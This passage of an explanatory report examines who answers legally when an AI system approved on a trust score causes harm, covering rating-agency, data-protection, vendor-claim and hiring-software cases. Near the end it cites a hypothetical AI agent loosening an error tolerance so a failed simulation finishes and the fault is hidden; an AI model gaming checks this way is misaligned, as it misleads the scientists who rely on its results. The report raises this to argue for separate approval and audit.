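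To distinguish these explanations, the company could tell a random half of the units that a review board will ask approvers to justify on the merits their approval of any system that fails, whatever its grade. Approvers in those units would learn the same minimum, but it would protect them less from blame. If announcing the minimum raises approvals less in those units, fear of blame is probably part of the explanation.

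Researchers would have to start keeping records before the approval meeting. They would need every proposal, including withdrawn ones, and an estimate of the chance of failure that the approver made before seeing the score. They would then record the decision, any added safeguards, the reasons for each override and all incidents over the following year. People who don't know the grades should classify the incidents, because staff who know a system got a C may look harder for problems.

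The company can't see how a system would have performed in use if it refuses to deploy it, just as a court can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. The company could run some of the rejected systems on copies of real requests without letting the outputs reach anyone. This would reveal wrong answers and attempted leaks, but not how customers would have reacted.

If scores lowered the approval rate from 80 to 65 percent, researchers would need about 140 decisions with scores and 140 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. In practice they would need somewhat more, because decisions within a unit tend to be alike. One large company could supply that many decisions, but several companies would have to pool their records to detect a fall in failures, as the earlier calculation showed.

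The companies would also have to agree, before seeing the results, to publish them. Otherwise, a company that found its scores were useless, or that managers had overridden warnings before a serious incident, would have a strong reason to withhold the results. Hospital networks may be the best place to start, because many use the same vendors' models and they already record patient outcomes.

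## Court rulings and laws on who answers for a scored decision

If a manager approves an AI system because of its good trust score and the system harms someone, the score may help in court, depending partly on whether that person sues the rater, the vendor or the deployer. No court appears to have ruled yet on a composite trust score for an AI system. The closest rulings concern credit ratings, scores of people, and companies' claims about their own products.

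### A AAA rating in Australia

The clearest ruling against a rater concerns a financial product that the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006, a ten-year bet on the cost of insuring companies' debts. Up to 15 times the investor's money was at stake, and the bets grew after losses. The trial judge's summary of her decision in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012) quotes the bank's comparison to a gambler who doubles the stake after losing.

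S&P would rate the product AAA only if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728 percent of simulations. ABN Amro told S&P in writing, five times, that the volatility of the underlying market had averaged 15 percent. The true figure was about 28 percent, which S&P could easily have calculated but didn't. With a realistic figure, the product would have missed the AAA standard. When S&P rated the version at the center of the case, it already knew that 15 percent was too low, but it gave that version a AAA without running the model again.

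Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of these notes from Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a company they had dealt with for years. In 2008 they got back less than a tenth of their money. Jagot held that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors, because a AAA rating implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion. She rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame. According to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency*, she thought it would have been "extraordinary" for them not to rely on the rating and LGFS's advice.

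The court divided three sets of losses as follows. StateCover was an insurer whose investments LGFS managed.

| Loss | S&P's share | ABN Amro's share | LGFS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The councils' losses | one third | one third | one third |
| LGFS's loss on notes it had kept (A$15.97 million) | half | half | none |
| LGFS's settlement with StateCover (A$3.175 million) | one third | one third | one third |

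LGFS relied on the AAA rating when it bought notes for itself, and it recovered its losses on them from S&P and the bank. But it also owed the councils a third of their losses, because it had misdescribed the notes and hidden its own interest in selling them. A deployer that relies on a carelessly assigned trust score could likewise have a good claim against the rater and still owe compensation to its customers.

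Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision against S&P in 2014. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that S&P owed a duty of care only for its opinion on the notes' creditworthiness, and only to people who invested in them, whether or not it knew who they were. S&P knew that investors were likely to rely on the rating, and the councils could not check it. CMS's *Financial lines* infers that investors who can assess a risk themselves, or who buy simpler products, would find it much harder to establish such a duty.

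By this reasoning, a rater that a vendor hires to reassure prospective customers is more likely to be held liable than one that publishes a leaderboard for anyone to use for any purpose. A small clinic that can't test an AI system resembles the councils, but a bank with its own security testers does not.

The injured party would also have to show that the rater had been careless. In the Bathurst case, expert witnesses agreed on which kinds of conditions a competent agency had to model, and the AAA standard was defined by a specific default rate. A trust score of B implies no particular failure rate, and AI raters have no comparable agreement on method. A vague grade may therefore be legally safer for the rater than a precise one, although it is less useful to the buyer.

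### Opinions and settlements in the United States

American rating agencies have long argued that ratings are opinions, protected by the First Amendment like newspaper editorials. The argument has had mixed success. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the First Amendment defense to ratings that went only to a select group of investors. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether those ratings were careless or dishonest. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected Ohio pension funds' claims against rating agencies, partly because it saw ratings as predictions rather than statements of fact.

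When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, it largely avoided the defense that ratings are opinions by focusing on what S&P had said about its own methods. S&P had promised that its ratings were objective and free from the influence of its business interests. It argued that these promises were too vague to rely on, but the judge disagreed. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it had broken the law. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in 2017. Because settlements set no precedent, other raters can still argue that their grades are opinions.

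Congress also tried to make the agencies easier to sue. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an agency could be liable as an expert if it consented to the use of its rating in a bond's offering documents. The agencies refused their consent, the market for some bonds froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings. Bradshaw (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, says the act's attempts to expand liability were neutered almost immediately, and argues that agencies should answer for negligence as well as recklessness. But as the episode shows, raters facing more liability may stop issuing ratings that buyers depend on.

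It is easier to take legal action against raters that don't do the work they advertise. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said that it rechecked every site each year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle in 2014. The FTC only had to prove that TRUSTe had skipped checks it had promised, not that any site was unsafe. An AI rater that advertises monthly retesting but doesn't do it would be open to the same charge.

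### When the score counts as the decision

Raters often say that they only supply information and that someone else decides. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, said this in the case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

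EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision, because lenders relied on the score so strongly that a poor one led to refusal in almost every case. The court noted that otherwise the applicant would have no one to explain the score. The scoring company could refuse because it had made no decision, and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

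The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court took its description of that behavior from the German court that referred the case. If banks often lent to people with poor scores, the same scoring method might not count as a decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the ruling extends the law to service providers that produce scores for others to use.

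In February 2025 the CJEU clarified what explanation a scored person can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had actually used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

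Neither ruling directly covers trust scores, because a grade for an AI model is not a decision about a person. But the CJEU's reasoning suggests that if a company automatically approves every system graded B or higher, the rater has in effect made the decision. Customers will still ask the company for reasons, so its purchasing contract should give it access to the rater's evidence.

### Vendors' accuracy claims

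Pieces Technologies sold software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data. Texas's attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer protection law, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals about the product's safety. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, the company must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check its claims.

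The remedy addresses the right problem, because what the figure means depends on which errors Pieces counts as severe and who looks for them. But the settlement gave the hospitals no money, and no court ruled on whether the figure was wrong. A hospital that relied on the figure would still have had to answer to any patient harmed by a bad summary.

The FTC has brought similar cases nationally. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, an independent test on general text found 53 percent accuracy, little better than guessing. The company had used a model trained mostly on academic writing, so here too the advertised figure didn't carry over to customers' uses. IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for the claim. Both companies agreed to orders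 that forbid such claims without reliable evidence, and neither order included a fine.

These cases make it risky for a vendor to advertise a number it can't support. They protect buyers less from a figure that is accurate but unrepresentative, such as the best of three genuine test results. A vendor that published only the best result and implied it was typical could be misleading buyers, but someone would first have to discover the other two results.

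### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the suit relies on federal discrimination law covering an employer's agents as well as the employer, so a vendor that takes over part of the hiring could itself be liable.

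In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40.

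Chang thinks the hardest cases are those in which software recommends and a recruiter decides. He would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, even if they are free to. Courts have not settled this, but if they adopt his test, they will use an employer's override records to help decide whether the vendor shares liability. Plaintiffs could also cite marketing claims about how much screening time the software saves. Trust-score issuers make similar claims about security reviews, and a plaintiff could quote those claims to argue that a grade had replaced a deployer's review.

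In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide group claim of age discrimination against Workday, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, including those of applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday built and ran the software from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable where its customers wouldn't be, but the judge replied that an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination.

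On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to end the group of applicants suing over age and to refuse wider groups covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The court would need to compare rejection rates for similar applicants.

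The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated. Workday argues, according to HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. Even if the age claim fails for that reason, the agency theory may survive because the race and disability claims rest on other statutes.

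Like SCHUFA, Workday says that its customers make the decisions. If courts reject that argument, the vendor will become liable alongside the employer. Vendors and employers can then settle by contract who pays. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal costs) with its customers.

### What deployers must do with a score

*State v. Loomis* is the leading American case on a decision-maker's use of a risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received a six-year prison sentence. The judge had seen a report in which COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its calculation secret, rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how it worked.

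Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider one, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Any report containing the score must include warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also say that some studies suggest the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders, and that its designers didn't intend it for sentencing.

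These are good warnings, but they don't specify how much a judge should discount the score. A judge who has read "high risk" can also find other reasons for a long sentence fairly easily. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it. Still, under the ruling a score can be one input to a decision but can't justify it alone, which would also be a sensible rule for a company's approval committee.

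In a small 2024 case, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded the customer about C$800 in total. Good test results might have helped Air Canada show that it had taken care, but they wouldn't have shifted responsibility to the chatbot.

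The EU's AI Act is more specific about the people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its human overseers can understand its limits, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

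These articles concern a system's outputs, so they don't directly govern a manager who reads a vendor's trust score before buying the system. Awareness may also be a weak remedy, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Requiring overseers to have real authority is probably more useful, because it makes it harder to appoint someone who has no power to refuse.

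Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Since October 1, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its automated tool or the tool's score, as Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* explains. But courts must consider any evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. The National Law Review quotes the law as covering the quality, recency and scope of the tests, their results, and "the response thereto". An employer that tested its software, found a problem and kept using it anyway would have created evidence against itself.

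### Disclaimers and liability caps

A deployer's contract with a rater may limit how much of a loss the deployer can recover. Software suppliers commonly provide their products "as is" and limit their liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $50,000 a year for a scoring service on such terms, and a system with a good score causes a $2 million loss, the company can recover at most 2.5 percent of that loss from the rater. For a free score, the cap would be zero. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce caps, for example in cases of fraud, but a company can't rely on them doing so.

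A rater's contract usually can't limit the claims of people who never agreed to it. Customers whose data leaks from a chatbot have no contract with the rater, just as the Australian councils had none with S&P. S&P's disclaimers didn't protect it from the councils' claims either, because an investor who knows that a AAA rating is only an opinion can still expect the agency to form that opinion carefully.

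A deployer can therefore be left with a large loss that it can't pass on. Even a rater with good scores may refuse liability beyond its fee, since a single mistake could affect hundreds of customers and bankrupt it. The deployer should treat the score as information, not insurance. If it needs insurance, it has to buy that separately or negotiate a higher cap on the rater's liability.

### The moral crumple zone

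When several organizations contributed to a failure, the blame may still go to one employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

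One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a misleading light on the control panel had made them think an open valve was closed.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 fits the idea only in part, because the safety driver had some control and deserved some of the blame. A self-driving Uber test car hit Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver was looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. US safety investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years'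 probation.

Trust scores could leave junior staff at a deployer taking the blame for decisions they had little control over. For example, an executive might set a minimum grade and require a junior analyst to sign the approval form for every system that meets it. Naming whoever set the minimum on the form would make it harder to blame the analyst alone.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that human operators know beforehand that misusing their authority could cost them their careers or lead to prosecution, while an AI agent risks nothing. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down, but the consequences fall on the people and organizations around it. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent that must rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen an error tolerance so that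 the job finishes, which would hide the fault. A scientist might hesitate to do this for fear of being caught.

DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable and that suing the company that uses it is enough. But he points out that liability influences an agent's action only if the organization has already turned it into restrictions, reviews and records. Otherwise, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". He recommends that the process proposing an action never be the only one that approves and audits it.

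His comparison assumes that the humans in charge fear the consequences. The experiments on delegation and blame suggest that a good score on file may weaken that fear. A manager who expects little blame could then be supervising an agent that has nothing to lose, and even a company that is certain to pay for any harm may have no one personally motivated to prevent it.

### Whether a good score is a defense

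No ruling or law described here lets a deployer escape liability just by showing that it followed a good score. Courts have also long refused to treat common practice as a complete defense. In 1928, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges and the coal aboard them in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a U.S. federal appeals court still held the owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because a whole industry can be careless. By the same reasoning, a deployer can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors also approve B-rated systems without further checks.

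A score can still be evidence of care. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later suggested a formula for negligence. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a data leak would cost $1 million and a deployer's own test would cost $20,000. If the test would cut the chance of a leak from 5 percent to 2 percent, it would save $30,000 on average, so skipping it is careless. Now suppose an informative grade has already brought the estimated chance down to 2 percent, and the test would only cut it to 1 percent. The test would then save $10,000, and the deployer can reasonably skip it.

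A meaningless grade would leave the chance at 5 percent, so the deployer should still run the test. A deployer that skipped it might escape blame if it had good reason to believe the grade, as the councils did. But it would need to explain why it believed the grade, which would be hard if it had never asked how often systems with good grades from that rater are faulty. A company that knew its certificate was false, as Delve's anonymous client says it did, would have no excuse.

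The value of this evidence depends on the type of claim. Care is central to negligence, but disparate-impact cases depend mainly on a practice's effect and whether the employer can justify it, so a careful employer can still lose. Statutes can also give testing more weight. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself if it found its own violation, for example through adversarial testing or an internal review while following NIST's framework for AI risk. This provision rewards the company for discovering a problem rather than for having a good score.

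A deployer that wants a score to help it in court should keep the test results, the reasons for its cut-off and a record of what it did about each weakness. The same records will hurt a company that ignored a failing privacy score because the system's overall grade was a B. Not testing also carries legal risk, at least in Connecticut, where a court must consider the lack of testing.
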